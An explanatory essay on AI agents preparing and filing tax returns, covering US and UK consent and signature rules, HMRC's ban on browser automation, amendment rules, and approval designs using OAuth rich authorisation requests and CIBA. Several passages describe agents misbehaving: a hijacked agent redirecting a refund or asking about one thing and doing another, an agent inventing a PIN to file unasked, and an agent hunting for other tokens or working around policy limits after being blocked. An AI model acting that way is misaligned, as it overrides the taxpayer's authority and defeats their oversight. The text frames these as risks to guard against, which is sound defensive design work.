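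The weak point is that the firm chooses the AI tool, not the client. A client who signed in 2025 agreed to let an adviser see their tax records, and couldn't have known that the firm would connect those records to ChatGPT a year later. The log could help investigators trace misuse, but it doesn't let the client refuse. A better consent would name the assistant and require a new agreement before the firm added another.

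The data also go far beyond pay. TaxStatus combines clients' returns with what employers, banks and brokerages have filed about them. The company says most firms that use it find more than 2.5 times the assets and accounts they currently oversee. TechIntelPro's *Jump Integrates First IRS-Verified Financials with TaxStatus* (2026) reports over 3,000 data points per taxpayer. The combined records can help the client, for instance by revealing a cryptocurrency sale missing from a return. The adviser can also see how much money the client keeps elsewhere, which is useful for selling services.

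Other tax connectors need much less access, so people can tell little from the word "connector" about what they are agreeing to share. TaxAct's connector for Claude answers general tax questions and requires no sign-in. Users turn on TurboTax's connector themselves in Claude's settings. A third lets an assistant check whether a supplier's name and taxpayer number match IRS records, according to an August 2026 press release on the site of WBOC, a US broadcaster.

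### The US rule on tax return information

Section 7216 of the US Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax return preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose or use a taxpayer's information for a purpose other than preparing a return, unless an exception applies or the taxpayer consents. The IRS regulation *Penalty for disclosure or use of tax return information* gives the maximum sentence as a year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both. A separate civil penalty of $250 per violation is capped at $10,000 a year. A preparer reaches the cap after 40 violations, so this penalty is a weak deterrent for a company with thousands of customers.

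"Preparer" here includes companies that present themselves as helping to prepare returns, even for free, and developers of software for preparing or filing them. It doesn't include someone who sends information to a preparer at the taxpayer's request, so an employer or payroll company that does only this is outside the rule. Once the tax company has the figures, section 7216 protects them and anything the company derives from them while preparing the return.

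A taxpayer doesn't have to sign a section 7216 consent just to have a return prepared. If the preparer does need one, the IRS requires it to state who will receive the information and which items they will get. For individual returns, IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2013-14* (2013) adds detailed requirements:

- The consent has its own page or screen, with wording that the IRS prescribes.
- The taxpayer must opt in. A box that is already ticked doesn't count.
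- To sign electronically, the taxpayer types their name, a PIN of at least five characters or something similar. The software can't fill it in.
- The consent lasts one year unless the taxpayer chooses another period.
- If it covers the whole return, it must tell the taxpayer that they can ask for a narrower disclosure.

The preparer also can't refuse to prepare a return because the taxpayer won't allow other uses of their data. In one IRS example, a company wants to use tax data for targeted advertising, and its software won't continue until the taxpayer clicks "yes" to a privacy statement. The IRS treats this consent as invalid.

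Typing a name takes longer than clicking a button, and the extra effort is meant to ensure that the taxpayer knows what they are agreeing to. An agent that operates a browser can also type the name. That signature would probably be invalid, because the procedure requires the taxpayer to type it, but the tax company might have no way to tell who did.

### Whether section 7216 reaches AI providers

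Taxpayers are free to disclose their own information, so they can upload a W-2 to a general-purpose chatbot. The AI provider is bound only if it counts as a preparer. A company that doesn't present its chatbot as a tax service has a good argument that it isn't a preparer. That argument is much weaker for a company that markets a dedicated tax product, such as Perplexity's Computer for Taxes.

The case is harder when a tax company sends a customer's W-2 to another firm's model. The tax company is clearly a preparer, so it needs either the customer's consent or an exception. IRS's *Permissible disclosures or uses without consent of the taxpayer* (2016) contains two exceptions that might apply. One covers disclosure to another preparer in the United States that doesn't make "substantive determinations", which means analysing, interpreting or applying the law. The other covers contractors who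 program, maintain or test tax software, if everyone who receives the data gets written notice of the section 7216 rules.

Commentators disagree about whether either exception covers AI. MY-CPE, which sells training to accountants, says none of the exceptions does. A law firm's note, MMMPressions' *Tax Return Information, Consent, and AI*, calls it prudent to get written consent from each taxpayer, but does not claim that the law always requires it. AI Lab Library's *Regulatory Foundation, Our Actual Obligations When Using AI on Client Work* considers it generally safe to use an approved US vendor without separate consent if the vendor is bound by contract and only extracts, processes or computes. But *Lesson 3* of the same guide concedes that general-purpose language models are "not clearly tax return preparers", and the preparer-to-preparer exception requires the recipient to be one.

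The need for consent depends largely on whether the model makes legal determinations, such as whether the taxpayer can deduct an expense, or only does clerical work, such as copying the pay figure from a W-2 into a draft return. In an IRS example, a firm must get the client's consent before asking another firm for advice on a deduction. A tax company could plausibly argue that the model is only a tool and that its own staff make the decision if an accountant reviews the question, but that is much less plausible if an agent settles it without review. If an agent does both kinds of work, getting consent is the safer course.

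The provider's location also matters. A US preparer needs consent before sending the data to a preparer abroad, and further restrictions apply to Social Security numbers. In one IRS example, a contractor in another country views data stored on a US server, and this still counts as disclosure abroad.

The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which oversees tax advisers, issued its first guidance on generative AI in June 2026. Under the guidance, advisers may put client data only into secure, enterprise-approved AI systems, according to Mondaq's *IRS Office Of Professional Responsibility Issues Introductory Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence Use*. A secure system makes a leak less likely, but the adviser may still need the client's consent.

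### Whether to ask separately about pay

A reasonable argument against a separate prompt is that someone who asks for a tax return expects the agent to look at their pay, and their bank statements already show the employer's name and the monthly net amount. Extra steps also annoy people. When HMRC launched the Income Record Viewer, feedback from ICAEW members focused on problems with the digital handshake, and ICAEW pointed out that an adviser could send the same link to several clients.

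Payroll records contain gross pay, tax deducted, benefits and a National Insurance number, which bank statements usually don't. Together these details make impersonation easier. HMRC has accepted details from a payslip or P60 as evidence of identity when someone sets up online access, so a thief who has them may be able to answer questions meant for the taxpayer. Payroll access is also controlled separately from bank access, so cancelling the bank's token does not disable a payroll login.

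The best compromise is for the agent's company to request access to bank data and pay data on one screen, with a separate unticked box for each. The IRS already allows several disclosures in one consent document if the taxpayer can select each one. The user would make one more click, and could connect their bank but type in the pay figures themselves.

How much the company needs to ask also depends on the source. A user who uploads a P60 decides to share it by choosing the file, so the company only has to say beforehand who will receive it. With HMRC's handshake or Form 8821, the user already authorises access separately, so another prompt is useful mainly if it names the AI provider. A payroll login needs its own prompt because it may let the agent change records as well as read them. One prompt per source is enough, even if the agent reads 12 payslips.

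### What the return needs

The table applies this to the taxpayer's 2025/26 return.

| Information | Does the return need it? |
|---|---|
| Employer's name and PAYE reference | Yes |
| Pay before tax and tax deducted in 2025/26 | Yes |
| Taxable benefits in 2025/26 | Yes, if the employer provided any |
| Student loan repayments taken from pay | Only if the taxpayer has a student loan |
| Tax code details | Only if HMRC is collecting underpaid tax through the code |
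| National Insurance number | Yes, to identify the taxpayer, but the language model doesn't need to see it |
| Pay for each month | No |
| Pay in other tax years | No |
| Pensions | Only if the taxpayer receives one |

In January 2027, the Income Record Viewer would show an adviser five tax years, from 2022/23 to 2026/27, although the return needs only one. The client authorises the Viewer as a whole, so the adviser's firm would have to enforce any narrower consent. Form 8821 is better in this respect, because the taxpayer specifies the years.

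For this taxpayer, the narrowest practical choice is the P60, plus a P11D (the form that reports benefits) if the employer provided benefits that the P60 doesn't include. An ordinary program could remove the National Insurance number before the model reads the document and put it back when the return is ready to file. The model would then receive little besides the employer, the pay and the tax.

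However, the agent would see only the jobs the taxpayer remembered. By January 2027, the taxpayer might have forgotten a few weeks of work for another employer in April 2025, which HMRC's record would show. Before filing, the taxpayer can check the list of jobs in their personal tax account without giving the agent access to the account.

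## Authority to submit a tax return

When the agent submits the return in the last of the 55 calls, the taxpayer tells HMRC that the figures are true and must answer for them if they aren't, whereas the taxpayer makes no claim to anyone when the agent fetches a payslip. Under HMRC's terms for its online services, a return that someone authenticates and sends over the internet has the same legal validity as a signed paper one.

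According to ICAEW, HMRC has reminded taxpayers that they are responsible for their own tax affairs even if they use an intermediary. HMRC also warned them to watch out for requests to sign blank forms. Giving an AI agent permission in May to file whatever it has prepared by January is much like signing a blank form.

### Checking, declaring and sending

A "submit" button can combine three acts:

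- **Checking** means comparing the figures with the records and the law.
- **Declaring** means stating to the tax authority that the figures are correct and complete.
- **Sending** means transmitting the return.

Other people and software can help check a tax return, and software can also submit it. Flanagan describes a marine surveyor with rental properties who has an online accountancy service prepare his return, then uploads the result to ChatGPT to look for errors. The declaration is harder to delegate, because on a UK return taxpayers declare that the information is correct to the best of their own knowledge and belief. Taxpayers who haven't looked at any of the figures have little knowledge on which to base that declaration, even if an agent has checked every one.

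Products for Making Tax Digital arrange these acts differently. According to HMRC's *Finalise your Income Tax position*, taxpayers who submit a return under the scheme declare that their information is correct and complete and that they have finalised their tax position for the year. LITRG, the UK's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, says the user confirms twice, first by agreeing the tax calculation and then by making the declaration. In Intuit's *Submit a final declaration for MTD Income Tax in QuickBooks*, the user opens and reviews each source of income before making the declaration. Zoho's *Final Declaration* also describes a review, but tells users that submitting the return itself confirms that their records are complete and accurate.

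A person who clicks Zoho's button after reading the return performs all three acts. If an agent clicks it, the declaration happens as a side effect of a tool call, and the taxpayer may never see its wording. It's safer for the agent to stop at a finished draft and leave the declaration to the taxpayer, which adds one step a year. An ordinary program can then send the return.

### Signing in to HMRC and granting a token

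HMRC's newer APIs use tokens, much like those for bank data, and the taxpayer signs in on HMRC's own page. According to HMRC's *Reference guide* for developers, the taxpayer sees a readable description of each scope before agreeing to it.

One scope can cover several functions, however, so a token that lets software send figures may also let it submit the declaration. The taxpayer's permission can last up to 18 months, long enough for the agent to file a return that didn't exist when the taxpayer signed in. A sign-in on HMRC's page therefore shows who gave the software access, but not whether that person has read the return.

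HMRC's *Terms of use* require developers to encrypt tokens and to report security breaches within 72 hours, and HMRC can cut off a developer who breaks the terms. Software for Making Tax Digital must also send fraud prevention data with its API calls. These data can help HMRC spot a suspicious connection, but they don't prove that a person pressed the submit button.

The taxpayer in the 55-call case is outside Making Tax Digital, and the rules for ordinary returns are less clear. Software for these returns has traditionally used an older group of APIs, which HMRC still supports for services that have nothing newer. HMRC's general terms say that the software will ask people who file this way for their user ID and password. But under a policy HMRC published in May 2026, typing those details into a product's own sign-in page counts as sharing them, which HMRC prohibits. The policy doesn't explain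 how to reconcile this with the general terms, so the taxpayer should ask the software company how its sign-in works before using the software to file.

The taxpayer could instead sign in to HMRC's website and copy the agent's 18 entries into the official form. This is tedious and risks typing errors, but it keeps the password from the agent and makes the taxpayer look at every figure.

### HMRC's rules on shared logins and browser automation

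HMRC (2026) published the policy on 27 May. It applies to individuals, organisations and software companies, and covers two practices that people often combine when they let an agent control a browser.

Nobody, including tax advisers, may ask for another person's sign-in details or use them to enter that person's account. HMRC allows tools that help people sign in to their own account, such as a password saved in their browser.

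HMRC bars software from imitating a person using Government Gateway, its long-standing sign-in service, whether to read data or enter it. The ban covers browser automation, screen scraping and scripted sign-in. It doesn't cover APIs that HMRC designed for software, including those for filing returns.

If the taxpayer signs in personally and then tells an agent to fill in the form, the agent never sees the password, so the taxpayer has a good argument that they haven't shared it. But the agent still clicks and types in place of a person, which the automation rule forbids. The approach the Bengaluru security specialist described using on India's tax portal would therefore break HMRC's rules, even if the taxpayer watched every click.

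HMRC says it may block an account when it detects unsafe access, and acknowledges that this could disrupt filing and lead to penalties for the taxpayer. A block would be particularly harmful just before a filing deadline, such as 31 January.

Many professionals already work in ways that HMRC forbids. ICAEW's *Agents reminded not to use clients’ login details* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which 58% of participating tax advisers had logged in to clients' accounts at least occasionally. The researchers suggested that HMRC's services for advisers might not provide the data advisers needed. According to Ross Martin, many firms also use automated tools to log in to their own adviser accounts and collect client data for dashboards. HMRC acknowledges that some workarounds developed because its APIs offered no secure alternative.

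The ban is sensible for submission, since HMRC already provides APIs for that. It is harder to defend for reading data that no API supplies. A taxpayer who wants an agent to check the list of jobs in their personal tax account may have no permitted option except to copy or download the list first.

The rule also refers to Government Gateway, a sign-in service that HMRC is replacing. Leonard (2026), in *GOV.UK One Login for HMRC*, says that since February some first-time users have signed in through GOV.UK One Login instead, and that existing users will follow. It would be unwise for someone with a new login to rely on the argument that a ban under Government Gateway's terms doesn't apply to them. In a separate paper in March, HMRC (2026) said, without mentioning Government Gateway, that it doesn't support automated browser interactions with its web services.

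### The promised clarification

In the May policy, HMRC said it was considering how "safe, secure and appropriate automation" should work and intended to say more later in 2026. In March it had promised guidance on supported and unsupported methods of access, without giving a date.

HMRC does not appear to have published this clarification by late November. HMRC (2026) had not updated the policy's landing page by 16 June. Recent amendments to HMRC's *The Tax Agent's Handbook*, up to 28 October, cover sign-in checks, technical support and advisers' registration numbers. The ban remains in force for now, though HMRC has until the end of December to meet its own timetable.

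### HMRC's guidance on generative AI

HMRC allows AI in tax software. In January 2026 it published *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, which cover commercial products that help people submit returns or other information. HMRC expects these products to be transparent, use reliable sources, keep people in control, protect data and meet ethical standards.

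The part on human control matters most for approvals. HMRC wants AI to support human judgment. It wants software to prompt users to check results "where needed", let them correct errors, flag complicated points, and recommend a tax professional where appropriate. The software should also remind users that they are responsible for the return's accuracy.

HMRC lets developers decide which steps need human involvement. A product could meet these expectations by asking the taxpayer to approve each of the 18 entries or by asking once before filing. A product that files without asking probably would not meet them. The reminder about responsibility is the weakest safeguard, because it makes taxpayers aware that they are responsible for mistakes but does not help them find any.

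Stronger rules are unlikely to take effect soon. In March, HMRC (2026) published a plan for standards that would cover the accuracy of calculations, warnings as people enter data, and audit trails of what users and systems did. About 90% of returns in 2024/25 came through third-party software, so the standards could affect most taxpayers. HMRC expects to test drafts with software companies until early 2027 and refine them later that year. The plan creates no enforceable requirements.

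The standards will apply only to products that connect through HMRC's APIs. They would not cover an agent that operates a browser, so HMRC relies on the ban and whatever technical controls can detect such an agent.

### Appointing a tax adviser

A taxpayer can instead appoint a tax adviser, who files with their own HMRC login. Before sending a return, the adviser must make a copy and ask the client to declare that its contents are correct to the best of their knowledge and belief. HMRC recommends that the adviser or the client keep the copy and the declaration.

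This separates the three acts well. The adviser prepares the return, the client declares it correct, and the adviser sends it. But HMRC doesn't require the adviser to send in the client's declaration, and its terms also mention a "File only" facility, which lets advisers file Self Assessment returns for clients who haven't authorised them in HMRC's records. The protection therefore depends heavily on the adviser's honesty and on what action HMRC can take against them afterwards.

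HMRC (2025) announced that advisers who deal with it for clients would have to register and meet minimum standards from May 2026. According to ABC Money's *Payroll-only advisers must register with HMRC by 17 February 2027* (2026), applicants need approved anti-money-laundering supervision and must not have relevant overdue returns or unpaid tax outside a payment plan. The legal entity registers, so an AI agent can't hold its own registration.

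It is less clear whether the company that sells the agent has to register. ABC Money reports that anyone paid to interact with HMRC about someone else's tax is generally a tax adviser, but that providing tax software falls outside the rules. A company whose product fills in a form at the user's direction is clearly a software provider, but one whose agent chooses which expenses to claim, files the return and answers HMRC's questions does much of what an adviser does. If HMRC treats the second company as a software provider too, it avoids the checks that apply even to an adviser who is a sole trader with one client.

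### The US signature and identity check

Americans sign an individual return under penalties of perjury. People who prepare their own return and file it online sign with a five-digit PIN they choose. To check their identity, the IRS also asks for their date of birth and either last year's adjusted gross income (total income less certain deductions) or last year's PIN. The IRS rejects the return if these details don't match its records.

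The new PIN proves very little by itself, because the IRS doesn't know it in advance and anyone could make one up. The IRS verifies the taxpayer's identity using the prior-year details, which appear in last year's tax records. A tax agent will often have read those records. An agent or a thief with a copy of last year's return can therefore pass the check without the taxpayer.

An Identity Protection PIN is stronger. The IRS issues this six-digit number to a taxpayer for one year, and it replaces the check against prior-year details. The IRS rejects an electronic return that has the taxpayer's Social Security number but not the right PIN. It tells taxpayers to reveal the PIN only to their tax professional, and only when they are ready to sign and submit. The same timing makes sense with an agent, because an agent without the PIN can't file early.

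When a professional firm files the return, the taxpayer can sign Form 8879, which authorises the firm to enter or generate the PIN. On the form, the taxpayer declares that they have examined a copy of the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge and belief. The firm must have the signed form before it sends the return, and must keep it for three years. If the taxpayer signs electronically and remotely, the firm's software must check their identity.

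The IRS also limits what the firm can change after the taxpayer signs. The taxpayer has to sign again if total income or adjusted gross income changes by more than $50, or if the total tax, tax withheld, refund or amount owed changes by more than $14. An agent that finds another deduction a minute after approval would often exceed these limits. (How software can tie an approval to one exact version of a return is a separate technical problem.)

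### Whether an agent that enters the PIN has signed

The IRS wrote these rules for taxpayers, firms and human representatives, and they don't settle how to treat a PIN that an AI agent types. The answer probably depends on what the taxpayer did beforehand.

If the taxpayer reads the finished return, declares it correct and tells the agent to enter a particular PIN, the signature is most plausibly the taxpayer's, because the agent has only typed the PIN. Form 8879 similarly lets an approved firm enter the PIN once the taxpayer has examined the return, but that doesn't establish that a consumer's own agent may do the same.

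If an agent invents a PIN, finds last year's income in a folder and files the return without asking the taxpayer, the taxpayer hasn't signed it in any ordinary sense, but the IRS's computers might still accept it. Under section 6064 of the Internal Revenue Code, a name signed to a return is evidence that the named person signed it unless that person shows otherwise. The taxpayer could have to prove that the agent acted alone, and would need the agent's logs to prove it.

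A general instruction such as "do my taxes and file them" falls between these cases. The taxpayer authorised a filing but couldn't have examined a return that didn't exist yet, so treating the instruction as a signature would be risky.

The agent can't sign as the taxpayer's representative either. US regulations allow a representative to sign an individual's return only in cases such as illness, a long absence from the country or special permission from the IRS. The taxpayer must also name the representative in a power of attorney, and can't name software.

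The IRS is stricter about a section 7216 consent to disclose tax data than about signing a return. A firm's software may fill in the PIN that signs the return, but the taxpayer must personally type the name or PIN that consents to disclosure. The difference makes some sense, because the taxpayer has already signed for the return separately, on Form 8879. A consumer product that lets an agent enter the PIN should likewise get a separate signature from the taxpayer first.

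In the UK, authentication replaces the PIN, but a return that an agent sends with the taxpayer's login or token still looks to HMRC like one the taxpayer sent. HMRC's published policies cover who may use a login and which tools may connect, but not whether an agent can make the declaration.

### Approving a pre-filled return in Sweden

Swedish taxpayers can finish a simple return quickly. Employers, banks and pension providers report figures to the Swedish Tax Agency, which puts them into a return and sends it to the taxpayer each spring. Someone with nothing to change can approve it with an electronic ID, and the agency has also accepted approval by text message or phone. In Norway, employees and pensioners can accept a correct pre-filled return by doing nothing.

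This looks like the careless approval that other systems try to prevent, but several features make it safer:

- The figures come from organisations that have no stake in the taxpayer's bill, and the tax agency already has them.
- A person who uses the short route can accept the return but can't change it, so a hijacked agent couldn't add a false deduction this way.
- Refunds go to a bank account that the taxpayer registers separately.
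- Taxpayers can generally ask for a correction for up to six years.

The Swedish agency also generally doesn't impose its tax surcharge for an error that it could have corrected from an employer's or bank's report.

Pre-filling is much worse at catching omissions, because the tax agency may not know about cash income, and some deductions, such as commuting costs, appear only if the taxpayer adds them. A quick approval is safe for someone with one job and a savings account but could be expensive for someone with income that nobody else reports.

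In the 55-call case, HMRC already has the UK taxpayer's pay and the tax deducted, and banks report interest to it. But it may not have received any report of the £12,000 of freelance income, and only the taxpayer has the evidence for the expenses. A Swedish freelancer would similarly have to add business figures before filing.

An agent's draft contains figures the agent chose and nobody independent has confirmed, though it may look like a pre-filled return. One-step approval would be reasonable for the pay and tax entries if ordinary software had compared them with HMRC's record, but the freelance entries need more attention. HMRC said in March that future APIs could include pre-population, which would make comparing entries with its record easier.

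### Correcting a return after filing

UK taxpayers can amend a return for 12 months after the filing deadline. Xero's *Get MTD for Income Tax ready* gives this period for returns under Making Tax Digital, and it also applies to ordinary returns, so the taxpayer in the running case has until 31 January 2028. HMRC asks people who file online to wait three days before making changes.

| Problem | United Kingdom | United States |
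|---|---|---|
| A wrong figure | Amend within 12 months of the filing deadline | File an amended return |
| Too much tax paid | After the amendment period, claim it back within four years of the end of the tax year (5 April 2030 for this return) | Claim a refund within three years of filing or two years of paying, whichever is later |
| Too little tax paid | Amend, or tell HMRC if the amendment period has ended, and pay the tax with interest | File an amended return and pay the tax with interest |
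| A refund sent to the wrong account | Contact HMRC and the bank; recovery isn't certain | The IRS can ask the bank to return the money but can't force it to |

An amendment corrects the figures, but the taxpayer may still owe a penalty and interest. Suppose the agent overlooks a £3,000 payment from a client, and the taxpayer pays tax at 20%. The missing tax is £600. If HMRC considers the error careless, it can add a penalty of up to 30% of that, or £180. It can reduce the penalty to nothing if the taxpayer reports the error before having reason to think HMRC is about to find it. Otherwise the minimum for a careless error is normally 15%, or £90. HMRC charges no penalty if the taxpayer took reasonable care, but it still charges interest on the late tax.

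Deliberate errors carry much higher penalties, and a knowingly false return can lead to prosecution. HMRC's proposed offence of recklessly making an untrue declaration could make it riskier to sign a return without reading it. Amending the return later might help the taxpayer's case, but the original declaration would still be untrue.

Some choices can't be reversed. For example, married Americans who file a joint return generally can't switch to separate returns after the filing deadline.

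A misdirected refund is the clearest example of harm that amending the return can't repair. A UK taxpayer can name someone else on the return, such as a tax adviser, to receive the refund, and the return then includes that person's bank details. A hijacked agent would need to change only a few fields to redirect the money. In the United States, if the bank won't return the money, the taxpayer may have to take it up with the bank or the account holder.

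### Records of how the agent reached its figures

Taxpayers who want to show that they took reasonable care will need evidence of what they checked, such as a log showing that they opened the freelance entries and corrected one of them. A log showing that they approved the return two seconds after it appeared would weaken their case.

HMRC may also gain clearer powers to see such records. Draft legislation for the Finance Bill 2026–27 would update its powers over computer records to cover digital information more broadly, including how software produced a tax figure. According to IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat*, the draft doesn't mention AI, but advisers connect it to AI based on its wording. HMRC can already charge an initial £300 penalty for failing to comply with an information notice.

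In Eastern Eye's *Your AI chatbot history could become part of a tax investigation*, Nimesh Shah of the accountancy firm Blick Rothenberg asks whether audit trails inside AI agents could fall under the powers too. HMRC replied that it can only request information where it has a lawful basis, and that it doesn't intend to go through everyone's use of language models. The changes aren't yet law, but a company that keeps a full log of an agent's work should tell users that HMRC might ask for it.

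### Whether an amendable return needs strong approval

Since taxpayers have a year to correct a UK return, a designer might argue that the agent should file it without approval and let the taxpayer correct it later. This argument has some merit, because most wrong figures can be corrected, while a late return brings an immediate £100 penalty even if no tax is due. An approval step meant to protect the taxpayer can therefore harm them if they forget to approve the return. HMRC also allows provisional figures if the taxpayer marks them as provisional, so filing on time and correcting later can be a responsible choice.

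The argument depends on someone noticing the error. A taxpayer who didn't read the return before filing has little reason to read it afterwards, especially after being told that HMRC has accepted it. Acceptance means only that the return passed HMRC's automated checks. If HMRC finds the missing client payment first, the taxpayer loses the chance of the lowest penalty.

Being able to amend a return later doesn't reduce the need for approval, because each amendment changes what the taxpayer has told HMRC. An agent that can amend a return without asking can replace correct figures with wrong ones. The taxpayer should approve an amendment as carefully as the original return.

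Because the taxpayer can amend the return, the agent can reasonably write its 18 draft entries without a prompt for each. The submission happens once a year and carries the taxpayer's declaration, so the agent should still get approval for it. Skipping that approval would save the taxpayer a few minutes, but the taxpayer could lose far more if the return gave the wrong bank account for the refund. The agent should start sending reminders well before the 31 January deadline, through a channel the taxpayer reads, and repeat them if the taxpayer doesn't respond.

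## Binding an approval to one exact action

Suppose the agent finishes the return and writes in the chat, "Your 2025/26 return is ready. Shall I file it?" The taxpayer types "yes", and the agent files it with the last of its 55 calls.

A taxpayer's "yes" to the agent's question is weak evidence that they approved the return HMRC received. The agent wrote the question, so the taxpayer may know only what the agent chose to mention. The agent also had to interpret the answer, which is harder if the taxpayer replied "yes, but did you include the March invoice?" If the agent can use the token for HMRC's service, it could also have filed without asking, and HMRC would have received the same valid token and return.

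A chat question is still useful for small matters, such as whether a train ticket was for work. It takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer will often correct an agent that has misunderstood the user. But it gives little protection against a hijacked agent, which can ask about one thing and do another.

### Moving the question outside the agent

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval to protect an action. Someone who takes over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the software then carries out. European payment rules already apply the second condition to online payments. The payer sees the amount and the payee, the authentication code is valid only for those two details, and changing either one cancels the code.

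For the tax return, the company behind the agent could run two programs on a server that the agent can't control. One, the approval server, asks the taxpayer for approval and records the answer. The other, the submission service, stores the finished return, holds the token for HMRC and files only what the taxpayer approved. The agent can request a submission but can't file the return itself.

| Method | Who writes what the taxpayer reads | Who receives the answer | What the approval covers |
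|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the chat | The agent | The agent | Whatever the agent takes it to mean |
| A one-time code typed into the chat | The agent | The agent | No particular action |
| A phone notice that contains the agent's summary | The agent | The approval server | One return, but the taxpayer has read only a summary |
| A phone notice built from the stored return | The approval server | The approval server | One version of the return |

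Programming agents often show an approval prompt that the program running the agent builds from the tool call. This is better than a question in chat because the model doesn't write the prompt. But the prompt usually appears on the computer where the agent works, so an agent that gains control of that computer might be able to answer it.

Kodathala and colleagues report that an agent system can carry out a different action from the one someone approved. Moving the approval to a separate server reduces this danger, but the taxpayer still has to trust the company that runs the server.

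### What ordinary scopes leave out

These tokens follow the OAuth 2.0 standard, in which a scope is a short label, such as "read_accounts". The software includes the label in its request, and the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, asks the user to agree to it.

The service's designers choose these labels in advance, so the labels work best for broad permissions that suit many users. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain that a scope works well for a request to read a user's profile but can't express a transfer of 45 euros to a named merchant. A label such as "submit_return" has the same weakness, because it would permit the agent to submit any return, including one it hasn't written yet.

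UK open banking works around this by having the company send the details of its request to the bank separately, before the customer logs in. Rich Authorization Requests, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in May 2023, give services a standard way to include such details in the OAuth request itself.

### Two requests for the tax return

A rich authorisation request contains one or more objects written in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values. Each object must have a type, and the service decides which other fields that type allows. This object asks for 12 months of statements from one account:

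```json
{
  "type": "account_information",
  "actions": ["read_transactions"],
  "identifier": "account-A",
  "from": "2025-04-06",
  "to": "2026-04-05"
}
```

The resulting token would cover all 12 calls for that account's monthly statements. A call for a transaction on 6 April 2026, or for anything in the second account, would fail. If the company doesn't know which account the taxpayer will choose, it can leave the identifier empty for the bank to fill in after the taxpayer ticks one.

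The authorisation server must reject an object that contains a field it doesn't recognise. Otherwise, a bank that didn't support the two dates could ignore them, and the token might then give access to the account's whole history.

The second object asks to submit one particular return:

```json
{
  "type": "tax_return_submission",
  "actions": ["submit"],
  "tax_year": "2025-26",
  "label": "Self Assessment return",
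  "hash_algorithm": "SHA-256",
  "document_hash": "9f2c...e41b"
}
```

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any length; the example shows only the first and last four characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

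The software has to write the return in one fixed format before it calculates the hash, because even an extra space would change the hash. The approval server should calculate the hash itself, from the same stored copy that it shows to the taxpayer. People can't tell from a hash which return it represents, so if the agent supplied both the hash and the label, it could attach a harmless label to a different return.

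Both objects are illustrations, and HMRC's APIs use ordinary scopes. But Lodderstedt and colleagues give similar examples, including a request for 30 days of access to a taxpayer's 2018 declaration and a request for electronic signatures on documents identified by their hashes.

When one object lists several values, the token permits every combination of them. An object that lists the actions "read" and "submit" and the tax years 2024/25 and 2025/26 would let the agent submit a return for either year. To let the agent read both years but submit a return for only one, the company needs two objects.

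### Asking on the taxpayer's own device

The agent may finish its work while the taxpayer is asleep or away from the computer. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets software start a request that the user answers on their own device, usually a phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies it for cases such as a call centre that needs to identify a caller, or a customer who approves a payment at a shop terminal.

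With CIBA and the submission object above, the tax return would go through these steps:

1. The submission service stores a copy of the finished return that the agent can't edit, and calculates its hash.
2. The agent's surrounding program sends a request to the approval server. The program proves its own identity, says which taxpayer it needs and includes the submission object.
3. The server replies at once with a request number and an expiry time. This reply means only that the server has accepted the request.
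4. The server sends a notice to the taxpayer's phone. The taxpayer opens it, passes an identity check and sees the details of the stored return.
5. The taxpayer approves or refuses. The answer goes straight from the phone to the server.
6. If the taxpayer approves, the server issues a token for that submission. If the taxpayer refuses or the request expires, the program gets an error instead.
7. The program presents the token to the submission service, which calculates the stored return's hash again, compares it with the approved one and sends the return to HMRC.

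The program can get the result in three ways. It can poll the server, by default no more than once every five seconds. The server can instead notify the program that an answer is ready to collect, or send it the token directly. A notification is convenient for a tax return because the answer may take days. But the server doesn't have to notify the program when a request expires, so the program should track the deadline itself.

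Slides for *Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP* (MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru, 2026) show a similar flow, in which an agent seeks a flight upgrade in the background. The user's phone lights up, and one tap gives the agent a limited token. One tap may be enough for an upgrade, but a tax return takes longer to check.

CIBA establishes that the user agreed, but by itself it doesn't limit the token to one action. The token can have ordinary scopes, which might permit any submission. The submission object limits the token to one action, and Rich Authorization Requests can carry such objects inside a CIBA request.

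Developers also shouldn't rely on CIBA's "binding message" to describe the return. This optional short text, such as the code "W4SCT" in the specification, appears on both devices so the user can match them. The requesting software supplies the text, so a hijacked agent might be able to choose it. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, requires the message in its own version of CIBA and uses it to state the purpose of the request. When an agent makes the request, the server should write that statement from the stored return.

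### Limiting how long and how often an approval works

The request and the token need different time limits. In the CIBA specification's example, the request expires after 120 seconds, which is too short for someone to read a tax return. The program can ask for more time, but the server decides whether to allow it. Three days would be reasonable in early January. The token needs to last only a minute or two, because the program can use it as soon as the taxpayer approves.

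The token should also work only once. CIBA makes the request number single-use, so the program can't collect a second token with it, but it could still use the first token twice. To prevent this, the submission service has to record that it has accepted the token. CIBA also lets the server issue a refresh token, which software can exchange for new access tokens, but the server shouldn't issue one for a single tax return.

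If the connection fails just after the service sends the return, the single-use approval token no longer works, and the service may have no confirmation that HMRC received the return. The service should check for HMRC's receipt before requesting the taxpayer's approval for another attempt.

While the request is open, the surrounding program should save the agent's work and pause it. An ordinary program can wait for the answer without running the language model. Pausing also keeps the agent from looking for a way around the approval. In the OpenID Foundation (2026) announcement of two draft standards, Nick Davis of the identity company Okta said that agents that reach a policy limit now work around it "in increasingly complex ways". Okta sells products to control this, so he may be overstating the problem, but his description fits the earlier example of the agent that searched for other tokens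 after an authentication error. A refusal should therefore end the submission, and only the taxpayer should be able to restart it.

### Keeping a record of the approval

If HMRC later questions the return, a chat log that contains the word "yes" won't show which version the taxpayer approved. A useful record would contain:

- the exact return and its hash
- what the approval screen displayed
- who answered, how they proved their identity and when
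- the decision, including any refusal
- HMRC's receipt for the submission

The company should protect this record as carefully as the return and store it where the agent can't alter it. It would make sense to keep it for as long as the tax records.

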